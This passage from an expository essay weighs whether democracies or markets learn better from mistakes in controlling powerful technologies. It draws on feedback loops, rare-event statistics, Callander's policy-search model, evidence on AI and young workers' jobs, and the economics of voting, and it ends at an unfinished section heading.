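# Democracy, markets and other ways to control powerful technologies: weak feedback and complex causation

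## Voting and buying as ways to learn from mistakes

Societies control powerful technologies through elected legislatures, regulatory agencies, courts, insurers, and markets in which firms compete for customers. All of these institutions make mistakes, so it matters how quickly each one finds and corrects its own. Some economists and political scientists argue that democracies do this less well than markets, because voters and politicians learn less about the results of their choices than buyers and sellers do. If they are right, this matters for deciding who should control artificial intelligence and other technologies with large effects that nobody can fully foresee.

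Suppose a woman buys a washing machine and it floods her kitchen within a month. She knows what went wrong and which machine caused it, so she returns it and buys a different brand. If enough other customers do the same, the manufacturer has to fix the design or go out of business.

The same woman also voted for a party that promised a safety law. The party won and passed the law, which requires every chemical plant in the country to fit a second shut-off valve. Four years later, no plant has exploded, and she wonders whether the law worked. But no plant exploded in the ten years before the law either. Since it passed, two of the oldest plants have closed, and inspectors now visit the rest more often. She has never seen one of the valves. At the next election she will have one vote to judge the valve law, taxes, schools and everything else, and it will almost certainly not decide who wins.

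### The five links

Learning from a mistake, in the shop or at the polling station, takes a loop with five links:

1. A decision has a result.
2. Someone observes the result.
3. Someone traces the result to the decision.
4. Someone with power over the decision cares about the result.
5. That person can change course.

A failure at any one step is enough to stop the learning. A minister may know that a rule has failed but lack the votes in parliament to repeal it. A factory owner may know that his solvent is poisoning a village downstream and be able to stop, but carry on because he loses nothing by it.

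Feedback is information about the results of a decision that reaches the people who can change that decision and affects what they do next. An accurate table of accident figures is not feedback if no official reads it. Feedback is weak when it comes late or rarely, when chance variation obscures it, when people cannot easily trace it to the decision, or when it matters little to whoever decides. The problem also occurs outside politics. *Weak Feedback, and Minimal Differentiation in Research Spontaneous Orders* (Sutter, 2010) applies the term "weak feedback" to academic research, where most researchers work inside universities, pursue reputation instead of profit, and are one another's main readers.

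Attribution means working out which decision, if any, caused an observed result. This is easy for the washing machine, but for the valve law it requires a comparison with the same country over the same four years without the law, which nobody can observe. Attribution is hardest under complex causation, where a result depends on many interacting causes, long causal chains or thresholds, so that no single cause is easy to identify.

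Two terms from economics describe who bears the results. An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction, such as the poison's harm to the village. A public good is something people can enjoy without paying, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Safety from explosions is a public good for everyone who lives near a chemical plant, since a household that paid nothing towards the valve is as safe as one that did. Sellers have trouble charging for such goods, so markets tend to supply too little of them, and governments respond with taxes and binding rules. Both terms matter a great deal for transformative technologies, meaning those that can change the economy, security or living conditions of whole societies. Electricity was one such technology, and few of the people whose lives it changed had a part in the decisions to build the first power stations.

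### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between markets and politics grew out of an older argument about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how a society can use knowledge that no single person has, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. His answer was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, and they don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. In terms of the five links, Hayek's claim is that people can adjust in the right direction without doing any attribution themselves. However, he was arguing against central planning of a whole economy. He did not compare markets with elections, and a legislature that sets a safety rule is very different from a central planning board.

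Douglass North, a Nobel laureate in economics, did much to extend the idea of transaction costs to politics in *A Transaction Cost Theory of Politics* (1990). Transaction costs are the costs of making a deal and holding people to it, including the cost of finding out what one is getting. In a 1994 lecture, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), North explained that buyers can weigh and measure goods and courts will enforce the contract, whereas in politics people exchange promises for votes and the voter has little incentive to be informed. He still thought transaction costs were high in economic markets, but he judged political markets "far more prone to inefficiency".

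*Why transaction costs are so relevant in political governance*, a survey of the research that North and others began, lists sixteen reasons for the difference, several of which bear directly on feedback. Politics has no equivalent of money, so legislators barter by supporting each other's bills. No outside party can make a politician keep a campaign promise. Political contracts are vague, and many are only tacit, so it is hard to establish afterwards that anyone broke one. Officeholders also sometimes make information harder to get to serve their own ends, deliberately cutting an observation link that was already weak for the other reasons.

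Hayek saw the market as an order that nobody designed and the state as an organisation that somebody ran. Public choice, the branch of economics that studies voters and officials as people with ends of their own, made this contrast hard to maintain, because what a democracy does also emerges from the choices of many people. *Emergent Politics and the Power of Ideas* (Martin, 2010) proposes feedback as the dividing line. Markets have tight feedback from the "extended order" (Hayek's name for cooperation among vast numbers of strangers), and polities lack it. Martin concludes that ideas matter more in politics than in markets. A baker with mistaken ideas about bread soon loses customers, but a party can keep a false theory of crime for decades if it never gets clear feedback on the results of acting on it.

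### The opacity of politics

The fullest account of the contrast comes from Pierson (2000), a political scientist who was not arguing for markets. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, he wanted to explain why political arrangements become so hard to reverse once a country has adopted them. Part of his explanation is what he calls the complexity and opacity of politics, which he shows by first describing economic life.

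Firms try to make profits, and profit is a fairly simple measure of their performance. Prices help managers see how conditions outside the firm affect that performance, and workers can find out what other employers pay. Choices soon have visible consequences. A person who takes a better-paid job sees her income rise, and one who buys a car sees her savings fall. The quality of most goods becomes clear before long, and people buy many goods often enough to try the alternatives. Shoppers also have little need to coordinate with each other. A shopper can switch brands of coffee today and get the whole benefit of the change. Pierson grants that real markets are often complex and confusing, but he claims that prices, repeated dealings, independence from other people's choices and short causal chains greatly help people in the economy to correct their mistakes over time.

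Politics, in his description, lacks each of these aids, so mistaken beliefs often survive. It has no "measuring rod of price". People in politics pursue many different goals, so they may disagree about whether a policy succeeded even when they agree about what happened. Much of what governments do is hard to observe or measure, and when a system is clearly performing badly, it is even harder to tell which part is responsible and what change would help. Most citizens take part only occasionally, by voting, which is an imprecise tool, and their votes count only in aggregate. Long delays and complex chains of causes can separate a vote from its effects.

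They may even grow stronger. Pierson draws on work in psychology and organisation theory which suggests that people in situations that are hard to understand rely on a "mental map", accepting information that fits it and filtering out the rest. They share these maps with others, which makes the maps hard to give up. He calls this self-reinforcement "positive feedback", meaning that each step along a path makes the next step along the same path more likely. This differs from feedback in the sense of the five links, which should make further steps along a bad path less likely.

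Learning from mistakes requires more than observing results and attributing them to causes. People must also care about the results and be able to change course. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, which limits how badly the boss can treat her. A citizen can't escape a bad law as easily, and a public agency seldom has a rival that could take its customers. Long delays make this worse. An investor who expects a company to prosper in twenty years can buy its shares now. A politician who faces re-election in two years has little to gain from a benefit that arrives in twenty, especially if securing it requires sacrifices this year. In 1981 an adviser pressed David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American state pension. Stockman said he had no wish to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in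 2010.

Changing course is hard partly because the people who design political institutions want it to be. They expect their opponents to hold power one day, so they write rules that are hard to undo. Amending the United States Constitution takes several supermajorities, and some European Union decisions need unanimity. Such rules can encourage investment, as when a king accepts that parliament must approve his taxes and can no longer seize his subjects' wealth at will. But they make bad decisions just as hard to reverse as good ones.

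This contrast rests on general features of politics and markets rather than on measurements of how often either corrects its mistakes, and Pierson himself notes exceptions. He accepts that politics sometimes involves learning by trial and error, but denies that anyone can take it for granted. Feedback varies a good deal from one part of politics to another. Budget deficits and monetary policy have clear indicators, which make officials easier to monitor, and some institutional designs, such as an independent central bank, may lead officials to take a longer view. A government can also make changes that separate buyers and sellers would struggle to make, as when the British government put the move to metric measures into law and so got everyone to switch together. The choice of examples also somewhat favors markets, since a car and a job are choices whose results people live with every day.

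### The argument in five premises

One can use these materials to build an argument about powerful technologies. Its first four premises are meant to support the fifth, which is the practical conclusion.

1. Controlling a technology under uncertainty requires correcting mistakes, since nobody will get every decision right at the start.
2. Correcting mistakes requires all five links of the loop.
3. In democracies several of the links are weak, and they are weaker still when causes are complex.
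4. In markets the same links are stronger.
5. Markets should therefore control powerful technologies.

Few writers make the whole argument in this form, though most of its parts have defenders. *No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook, teaches the third and fourth premises almost word for word, saying that buyers' satisfaction produces prompt feedback while feedback on political choices is slight and late. *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets* comes close to the fifth. It would give markets priority because decision-makers have limited knowledge and imperfect motives, although it allows that firms and courts may be necessary where bargaining is costly. On the other side, Crooked Timber's *Cognitive Democracy* (2012) introduces a paper arguing that democracy will on average solve complex collective problems much better than markets or hierarchies do. *Democracy as a competitive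 discovery process*, by Cowen, Schliesser and Trantidis, treats democratic competition as a way of finding things out.

The premise about the five links is more defensible if it requires somebody to trace the cause, rather than everyone who adjusts. Hayek's users of tin respond correctly to a shortage without knowing its cause. Somebody in the tin trade knows that the mine has closed and acts on it, which changes the price, and everyone else responds to the price. Where nobody knows what is causing a harm, or those who know have no reason to act on it, no such knowledge affects the price.

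A fair test of the third and fourth premises would compare the two institutions on the same problem, but the washing machine and the valve law are different problems. According to *Why transaction costs are so relevant in political governance*, North observed that issues with high transaction costs tend to move from the economy into politics. Governments get the problems that buyers and sellers could not settle between themselves, and public goods are the standard example. Some of the murkiness that Pierson describes may therefore come from the problems themselves, and would remain whichever institution handled them.

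Suppose there is no valve law and the decision to install valves is left to the market. The plant's customers want solvent that is pure, cheap and on time. They complain the same day if a batch is bad, and leave if a competitor undercuts the price. But the risk of an explosion falls on the people who live beside the plant, most of whom have never bought any solvent. A plant that leaves out the valve can charge a little less and so gain customers. Its owner receives fast, clear and costly feedback about his product, but hardly any about the danger to the neighbours until there is an explosion. The fifth premise therefore follows from the others only if the market's feedback concerns the same harms that people want to control. diZerega (2025), in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, distinguishes kinds of social order partly by the signals they generate and partly by who has access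 to those signals. Both distinctions apply to the plant, since the signals are about solvent and come from people who buy it.

Defenders of markets can make the same objection to politics. According to a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, politics itself creates externalities because almost everyone bears the costs of policies over which they had no individual influence, while markets encourage people to take the costs of their actions into account. This objection has some merit. A voter who supports a foolish safety rule pays only a tiny part of what it costs, just as the owner who leaves out the valve bears only part of the risk. But the neighbours can vote even if they buy nothing, and the owner would think harder about the valve if a court or an insurer made him pay for the danger. How much of the harm falls on the person who decides, and by which route, has to be established for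 each technology and each kind of harm.

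## Delay, rare events and complex causes

Explosions were so rare that the voter who wondered about the valve law could learn almost nothing from four years without one. Even if small explosions had been common, and had become half as common after the law, she couldn't have said whether the valves or something else had made the difference. When causation is complex, people can have plenty of evidence that something changed and still be unable to trace the change to a decision.

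Either problem, rare events or complex causes, can occur without the other. When a footbridge collapses, engineers may trace the cause to a rusted cable within a week, but they can learn little from one collapse about how often such bridges fall. With asthma in a large city, the difficulty is reversed. Hospitals record thousands of attacks a year, so a 10% rise is easy to detect. But traffic, heating, housing and the pollen season may all have changed over the same years, and researchers cannot tell from hospital records alone which was responsible.

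The remedies also differ. When evidence is scarce, researchers need more cases or more information from each case. But ten more years of asthma records would help little if the same causes kept changing together.

Delay makes both problems worse. If a pesticide takes twenty years to cause cancer, an official who approves pesticides will see the full results of very few of her decisions before she retires. By the time people fall ill, they have also changed jobs, homes and diets, so researchers have more possible causes to rule out.

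### What twenty quiet years are worth

A small calculation shows how little evidence a rare event provides. Suppose one safety policy for a dangerous technology leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves 0.2%. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63% under the first policy and 18% under the second. Officials have adopted a policy but do not know which of the two levels of risk it leaves. Twenty years then pass without a catastrophe.

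The chance of twenty quiet years is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, under the riskier policy and 0.998²⁰, or about 96%, under the safer one. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 1.17. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, the officials should multiply their previous odds of having the safer policy by this ratio. If they began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely, they should now think there is a 54% chance that they have the safer policy.

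Waiting longer hardly helps. It would take about 86 years without a catastrophe to double the odds in favour of the safer policy, and about 286 to multiply them by ten. A catastrophe would be far more informative. Because one is five times as likely in any given year under the riskier policy, it would cancel the evidence from 200 years without one. But a society that waits for this evidence has to suffer the catastrophe first, and some catastrophes leave nobody able to learn from them.

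Even if investigators in this example could identify the cause of any catastrophe on the same day, twenty years without one would still favour the lower risk by a factor of only 1.17. More cases would help. Fifty similar countries with the same policy would together supply a thousand years of experience in two decades. They would have about ten catastrophes on average if the yearly risk is 1% and about two if it is 0.2%, a large enough difference to tell the two risks apart with some confidence. This works only if the countries are alike and their risks are independent. If they all bought the same faulty component, they would be closer to one case than to fifty.

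### Learning from one case, or none

Organisations that rarely see a disaster have to learn by some means other than counting disasters. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies, experiencing the rare event more richly and simulating experience. People can also try to learn from a disaster that has not happened, which explains the "fewer" in the title.

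An explosion at one of the chemical plants adds one to the total in a table of yearly accidents. But investigators who spend a year on it may learn that an alarm had been faulty for months, that the night shift never received the maintenance notes and that a manager had postponed a repair to save money. Other plants can then check for each of these weaknesses before they have an explosion. Flight Safety Foundation (2022), an aviation safety organisation, argues that commercial aviation has become so safe that accidents no longer supply enough lessons: "learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely". Drawing on March's work, it similarly recommends that airlines treat unusual events as detailed stories instead of single data points, and study ordinary processes as well as bad outcomes.

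Simulation can mean a drill, a computer model or a careful look at a near miss, which is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they are more common than catastrophes. Suppose that about a hundred occur for every catastrophe. In the example above, the riskier policy would then produce about twenty near misses in twenty years and the safer one about four, a difference that officials could see. However, this calculation depends on the ratio staying the same. A new policy might prevent the minor slips that make up most near misses but not the rare sequence of failures that causes a catastrophe. Or it might reward people for reporting near misses, so that the count goes up while the plants become safer.

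People also find near misses hard to interpret. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define them as events in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argue that organisations learn from them less easily than from obvious failures. When a leak stops just short of a flame, two managers can read the same accurate report and disagree about whether the safeguards worked or the plant got lucky.

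Studying a single event in detail has a similar weakness, because several stories may fit it. March and colleagues point out that organisations need to agree on an interpretation and also need it to be correct, and these aims can conflict. After the explosion, the company, the union and the inspectors might all agree that a faulty gauge caused it, because then none of them would be blamed. March and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't guarantee valid knowledge or better performance. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a later article on the same problem, gives a reason why results vary so much. Rare events make people uncertain, and uncertain people fall back on wishful thinking and on what they already believed, so the article treats the strength and content of those beliefs as decisive. For example, people seldom learn if they think they have nothing to learn. The article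 still concludes that active efforts to learn from rare events can bring large benefits.

### When more experience does not help

Plentiful experience can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the right actions or judgements. In a "wicked" one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The two safety policies are an example of missing feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) illustrates misleading feedback by retelling the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician with a reputation for spotting typhoid early. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues and predicted who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the infection.

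The physician had many cases and saw the results quickly, but each result strengthened a false belief. He could not see what would have happened to the same patients if he had not examined them.

Hogarth and colleagues explain such failures by distinguishing the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they have learned. Their main example is a manager who hires people based on a test. If the test's errors in predicting job performance are random, the environment is still kind, because the errors tend to even out as she hires more people. Other problems create a systematic mismatch between the two settings, which a larger sample might not correct. She sees how people with high scores perform but never sees the people she rejected. A local university may lower its standards without her knowledge, so that this year's applicants differ from last year's. Or the company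 may give its new hires excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is.

An environment that is kind in this sense can still have so much random noise that people predict worse in it than in a mildly wicked one. The distinction is useful mainly because it separates errors that more cases will reduce from errors that may remain even with more cases.

A safety regulator can face all of the manager's problems. If plants close after a serious accident, a survey of the plants still running will leave out the worst records. If new plants use a different process, the accident history of the old ones is a poor guide. This second problem is common with new technologies, because experience comes from earlier versions and the decision concerns the next one. A changing environment can be kind if people can infer the pattern of change from what they have seen, as they can with the seasons,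 but with a new technology they often can't.

One remedy is to build a kind environment artificially. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the simulated results of a random process one after another, and the participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. An official could use the same method to watch a thousand simulated centuries under each of the two safety policies. She would get a good feel for the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.2% risk. But she would have put both numbers into the simulation herself, so she couldn't use it to find out which of them describes her own country.

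### Why causes are hard to trace

The physician's story is already partly about attribution, since he needed a comparison that he never had. Even honest, complete and plentiful records can leave a cause in doubt, for several reasons:

- The counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise) is missing, as it is when a city bans diesel vans and asthma then falls.
- Confounding occurs when something else affects both the supposed cause and the result. Richer cities may be more likely to ban diesel vans, and their residents may also smoke less.
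- Causes interact when the effect of one depends on another. Exhaust and pollen together may set off attacks that neither would set off alone.
- A threshold is a level below which a cause has little visible effect. A river absorbs the waste of nine factories, and the fish die when a tenth one opens.
- Many actors may contribute. A million drivers each add an amount of smoke too small for anyone to notice.

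Better records can deal with some confounding. If researchers know how rich each city is and how much its people smoke, they can compare cities that are alike in both, though they may overlook some other difference. Where there are interactions and thresholds, even complete records can leave it unclear which cause to blame. If all ten factories put the same amount of waste into the river, a full record of the waste and the fish would not settle which factory killed them. Blaming the tenth because it came last seems arbitrary, since closing any of the others would also have saved the fish.

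Thresholds also make experience misleading in the way Hogarth describes. Nine factories opened and the fish survived each time, so anyone learning by trial and error would have grown more confident just before the fish died.

Weak attribution does not always prevent control. The town can limit total waste without deciding whose waste did the damage, as long as somebody knows that waste is killing the fish. With the million drivers, everyone may know what causes the smoke, but no driver has much reason to stop, so the loop fails at a later link.

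### Searching for a good policy

A country might fail to find a good policy even if it faced none of these obstacles, and everybody saw the exact result of each policy at once and knew that the policy had caused it. *Searching for Good Policies* (Callander, 2011) reaches this result with a model in which voters and politicians find out what policies do only by trying them.

The mathematics appears in an earlier working version, Callander (2008). In the model, a policy is a number, such as the strictness of a safety rule, and it leads to an outcome that is also a number. An outcome of zero is the balance between accidents and costs that the median voter likes best (half of the other voters want more safety than she does and half want less). A positive outcome means too many accidents, and a negative one means too much cost. The median voter's loss is the square of the outcome. Two candidates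 compete for her vote, and both end up offering the policy she expects to be best.

In the model, the line from policies to outcomes is a Brownian motion, a jagged random path. Physicists use such paths to describe movement over time, but here the path runs across policies, from lax to strict. People know its average slope (the drift, μ) and how jagged it is (the variance, σ²), but not the path itself. They start with one known point, the outcome of the current policy, and each new policy they try reveals another.

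If a policy with outcome *o* is the furthest that anyone has tried in one direction, then for a policy a distance *x* beyond it:

- the expected outcome is *o* + μ*x*
- the variance, which measures the uncertainty, is σ²*x*

Every trial therefore changes what people expect from policies further along, but uncertainty grows with distance, so they learn most about nearby policies. In many earlier models the unknown was a single number, so one trial revealed the effect of every possible policy. In Callander's model, one trial never reveals the whole path. The path can also turn in the wrong direction, so that a stricter rule leads to more accidents.

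The median voter's expected loss is the square of the expected outcome plus the variance. In his simulations, Callander sets the drift μ at −1 and the variance σ² at 4 per unit of policy change, so moving a distance *x* from a policy with outcome *o* has an expected loss of (*o* − *x*)² + 4*x*. This is smallest when *x* equals *o* − 2. The voter therefore wants a reform with an expected outcome of 2, although her ideal is zero, because getting any closer to zero is not worth the extra risk. In general, she aims for an expected outcome of σ²/(2|μ|), so she accepts worse outcomes when the variance is higher. If the present policy's outcome is already that close to zero, she keeps it.

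Suppose that the present outcome is 5, so keeping the policy gives her a loss of 25. Making the rule stricter by 3 has an expected outcome of 2 and a variance of 12, for an expected loss of 16, so the country tries it. By bad luck, the outcome is 8. If the country continued, she would want to make the rule stricter by another 6, with an expected loss of 28. Returning to the old rule gives her a certain loss of only 25, so the country does that instead. Because people learn nothing new from a policy they have already tried, they face the same choice at every later election and never experiment again. If the outcome had been 7 instead of 8, the expected loss from continuing would have been 24, and the search would have gone on.

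Callander describes policymaking in this condition as "stuck". Everyone in the model knows that a policy with the ideal outcome exists somewhere along the line, but the search ends because a bad result in one place makes the next step look too risky. This happens even though nobody has deceived the voters, no lobby has interfered and no official has neglected his work.

Sometimes a trial overshoots instead, for example by moving the outcome from 5 to −3. The ideal then lies somewhere between two policies already tried, and candidates search between them. Uncertainty is greatest at the midpoint and falls to zero at either policy, so a new trial is less risky. Voters also become harder to satisfy in this phase and may reject a result they would have accepted earlier.

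In Callander's simulations, with 10,000 runs for each starting point, the search for a good policy often ended well, but it got stuck in more than 17% of runs from every starting point and in up to half of runs from some. On average, the policy changed about 1.5 to 4 times before it settled. A very bad starting point often led to a better final result than a moderately bad one, because voters were willing to make large changes. A mediocre policy is the more lasting danger in this model, because voters are unhappy with it but not enough to want to experiment.

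The voters in the model care only about the present period, which makes getting stuck more likely. They bear the risk of an experiment, but most of the knowledge it produces benefits later voters, so that knowledge is a kind of externality. More patient voters would experiment more, but Callander reports that some chance of getting stuck remains as long as they discount the future at all. He also found, in the published article, that uncertainty about what voters want improves policymaking over time.

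The same mathematics applies outside elections. Because both candidates offer what the median voter wants, the model works like one person searching alone. *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error* (Callander 2011) applies the same kind of search to product development. A market has the advantage that ten firms can try ten designs in the same year, while a country usually has one national rule at a time, unless it lets regions try different ones. But a firm that expects its rivals to copy whatever it discovers has the same reason as Callander's voters to let others experiment.

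Real policy trials are much less tidy than those in the model. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began to steer the economy by targeting growth in the money supply, and it gave up three years later after mixed results. Callander cites the economist Benjamin Friedman's view that people learned so much from the episode because it was so radical. But the outcomes of a central bank's policy also depend on many other things, whereas in the model each outcome results from a single policy. The model also keeps the path fixed. If a technology changes quickly, the path may shift between trials, and old results would then be much less useful.

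### AI and the jobs of young workers

There is plenty of evidence in the dispute over AI and young workers, but it is poor at showing how much of the change in employment AI caused. The dispute concerns "AI-exposed" jobs, such as programming and customer service, in which AI systems can do many of the tasks. The best-known findings come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that used payroll records covering millions of American workers. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs at 19% below that of their peers.

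With so many records, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. But researchers cannot observe the same labour market without AI, so they have to compare the young workers with the peers instead. That comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are alike in everything except their exposure to AI.

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can also do from home, so they may differ from less exposed jobs in how much remote work they involve. Beginners learn partly by sitting beside experienced colleagues, so a firm whose experienced staff work from home may find beginners slower to train and hire fewer of them. Remote work would then be a confounder, because it is common in the same jobs as AI and could also reduce the hiring of beginners.

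Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested whether remote work explained the decline in their 2025 paper. They left out the occupations that people can do from home, and the decline remained. That is a good reason to doubt that remote work explains everything. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test didn't measure who actually works from home, and because leaving out those occupations also removed many of the jobs in which AI is most useful.

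Other studies find no spike in unemployment among graduates. This is compatible with the Stanford finding because the two measure different things. Not everyone aged 22 to 25 is a graduate, and a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed. In a hypothetical group of a thousand graduates, 200 would normally have gone into the most exposed jobs. If 19% of those jobs disappear, 38 people have to look elsewhere. If 30 of them find other work, unemployment rises by eight people in a thousand, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary fluctuation. The unemployment studies are therefore good evidence that graduate employment as a whole has not collapsed, but they could miss a serious loss in particular occupations.

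More payroll records of the same kind would not do much to separate AI from remote work. What would help is evidence on which the two explanations disagree:

| Evidence | If AI is the main cause | If remote work is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs that people must do on site | Young workers lose ground there too | Little or no gap |
| Firms that bring staff back to the office | The gap remains | Hiring of beginners recovers |
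| Similar firms that adopt AI at different times | The gap opens after each firm adopts it | The date of adoption makes no difference |
| Exposed jobs before useful AI tools arrived | No unusual gap | A gap opens as remote work spreads |

The row about adoption dates is probably the most useful, and using it requires records that link each firm's use of AI to its hiring. Researchers would also have to track individuals to see whether those missing from the exposed jobs are unemployed, studying or working in the café.

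Even very good data might not show how much of the loss of beginners' jobs is due to AI and how much to remote work. A manager with beginners in the office might keep training them despite AI, and a manager whose team works from home might have kept hiring beginners if AI had not offered an easier way to get the work done. If hiring stops only when both changes occur together, the loss can't be divided between them. Thousands of firms also made the decision separately, and many may have left just one or two posts unfilled.

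On this evidence, something has gone wrong for young workers in these occupations. AI is a plausible cause, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of other possible causes. Governments still have to decide whether to act or wait. Paying firms to train beginners might help under either explanation, but a tax on AI use would be a mistake if the real problem were people working from home.

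### What experiments and statistics can recover

This pessimism is largely unwarranted where a good comparison group exists, because economists can then recover causes from messy data. Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI tool reduces the hiring of beginners. It recruits a thousand willing firms, gives the tool to 500 of them chosen at random and compares the two groups a year later. Because the choice was random, the groups differ only by chance in wealth, management, remote work and all other characteristics, including those nobody thought to measure. The researchers can therefore estimate the tool's average effect without understanding how it changes hiring.

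Sometimes a law makes a comparison possible without a lottery. If the valve law applied only to plants that store more than 100 tonnes of solvent, researchers could compare plants just above the limit with plants just below it. If the law took effect in the north two years before the south, researchers could use the south to estimate what would have happened in the north without the law, as long as accident rates in the two regions had risen and fallen together beforehand.

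These methods help identify causes, but they may not solve the problem of having too few events to study. If the earlier yearly risks of 1% and 0.2% applied to individual plants, then by the usual formula a one-year trial would need roughly 1,500 plants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional level of statistical significance. A large industry might manage that. But if the risk is of a national catastrophe, the trial would need about 3,000 countries, far more than exist, and no government would agree to join the riskier group.

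The two groups must also not affect each other. If the 500 firms with the AI tool hire fewer beginners, some of those beginners will apply to the other 500 and get jobs there. Hiring then falls in one group and rises in the other. Even if every firm's figures are accurate, the difference between the groups exaggerates the total loss, because it includes hiring that shifted to the other group as well as jobs that disappeared.

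When a technology reaches everyone at once, researchers have no unaffected group to compare with. If a developer releases a new AI model over the internet, firms in every region can start using it on the same day. Researchers can still compare heavy users with light users, but firms choose how much to use the model, so the two groups probably differ in other ways. The comparison also misses any effect that all the firms share. Suppose that AI reduces the hiring of beginners by 10 percentage points everywhere, because even firms that barely use it expect to need fewer people soon, and by another 5 points among heavy users. Even a flawless comparison would find only the extra 5 points. To find the other 10, researchers would have to compare the present with the past, but interest rates, remote work and much else have also changed in the meantime.

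A developer or a government can keep a comparison group by releasing a technology in stages and choosing by lot who gets it first. It has to decide this before the release, because nobody can recreate an unexposed group afterwards. The stages must also last long enough for the effects to appear. If one group of customers gets a model three months before the rest, researchers may learn a good deal about how it changes a working week, but will learn very little about a harm that takes five years to develop.

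## What voters learn from the results of policy

A government that releases a technology in stages may learn a lot about its effects. But in a democracy, voters decide whether that government stays in office, and few of them will read an evaluation of the release. Elections are therefore the natural place to start testing the third premise of the argument for markets, that several links of the learning loop are weak in democracies.

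Governments can learn from elections even if voters know nothing about policy. In retrospective voting, people reward or punish incumbents for how things went under them. A voter whose wages have risen votes for the government, and one who has lost his job votes against it. They only need to observe the results and care about them and, like Hayek's users of tin, don't have to know why they happened. A politician who wants to stay in office has a good reason to work out which policies raise wages.

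*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) reports that scores of studies have found that voters tend to keep governments in good economic times and remove them in bad ones. But so many things affect a national economy that it is hard to tell whether such voting holds governments to account. For example, a government may win re-election because the price of oil fell.

Voters usually have no result by which to judge a policy meant to prevent a rare disaster. In a town that has a serious flood once a century on average, the chance of one during a mayor's four-year term is about 4%. In the other 96% of terms, a mayor who built a flood wall and a mayor who didn't have the same record on floods, but the first spent more money. Voters who want to reward the first mayor have to learn about the wall itself, which takes time.

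### What one vote is worth

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most voters have little reason to spend time studying policy. Suppose one candidate's policies would be worth $1,000 more to a voter than the other's, and she has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Her expected gain from choosing correctly is a hundredth of a cent. If she studies the candidates for ten hours and values her time at $20 an hour, she gives up $200 worth of time, two million times her expected gain. Economists call her decision not to study them rational ignorance. She might well spend an hour reading reviews of washing machines, because she will certainly get the one she picks.

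This calculation counts only what the voter gains for herself. If the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, the total at stake is $300 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election is worth $30,000. *Vote for Charity's Sake* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2008) uses this reasoning to estimate that a vote in a battleground state such as Colorado or New Mexico may be equivalent to giving $30,000 to $50,000 to others. Science News' *Counting how votes count* explains that the argument depends on how fast the benefit to the country rises, and the chance of deciding the election falls, as the population grows. If the two change at the same rate, a vote is worth as much in a large country as in a small one.

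The philosopher Toby Ord gives a short proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that the chance can't fall much faster than that unless the result is a foregone conclusion. He assumes that the possible vote shares form a single hump, so that results become steadily less likely on either side of the most likely one. If the peak is on the favourite's side, the results in which the underdog wins cover half of the range from 0% to 100%, and none of them is more likely than a tie. So if *n* people vote and the underdog's chance of winning is *u*, a tie must have a chance of at least about 2*u*/*n*. With 10 million voters and an underdog who has a 25% chance, that minimum is about 1 in 20 million.

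Ord's proof covers elections decided by a single total of all votes. American presidential elections are decided state by state, and in 2008 a voter's chance of deciding the outcome was at best about 1 in 10 million. For a voter in California it was closer to 1 in a billion, so her expected stake in the same policies would be $300.

The $30,000 estimate is also correct only if the voter knows which candidate is better. If she picks the wrong one, she does $30,000 of expected harm, and if she chooses at random, the expected value of her vote is zero. An altruist therefore has a reason to study as well as to vote. Switching from the wrong candidate to the right one is worth $60,000. If a few evenings of reading made her five percentage points more likely to choose correctly, they would be worth about $3,000 to the rest of the country. Whether she does the reading depends on how much she cares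 about other people. If she values a stranger's dollar at one cent, those evenings are worth $30 to her.

Most people may not vote to influence the result. The economist Robin Hanson proposes a test on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Someone who earns $20 an hour and takes half an hour to vote gives up $10 worth of time for one vote, so if she votes to influence the result, she should be willing to pay $10,000 to cast a thousand votes in secret. Hanson very much doubts that typical voters would. If he is right, they vote mainly out of duty or loyalty or for the company, and none of these motives requires them to know anything about policies such as flood walls. But his test is a thought experiment, and people might refuse to pay because they think a thousand votes for one person is unfair.

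Gelman does not claim that public-spirited voters are well informed. Citing Bryan Caplan, he notes that the social benefit can determine people's votes even if they perceive it inaccurately. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) reproduces the passage.

### Whether mistakes cancel out

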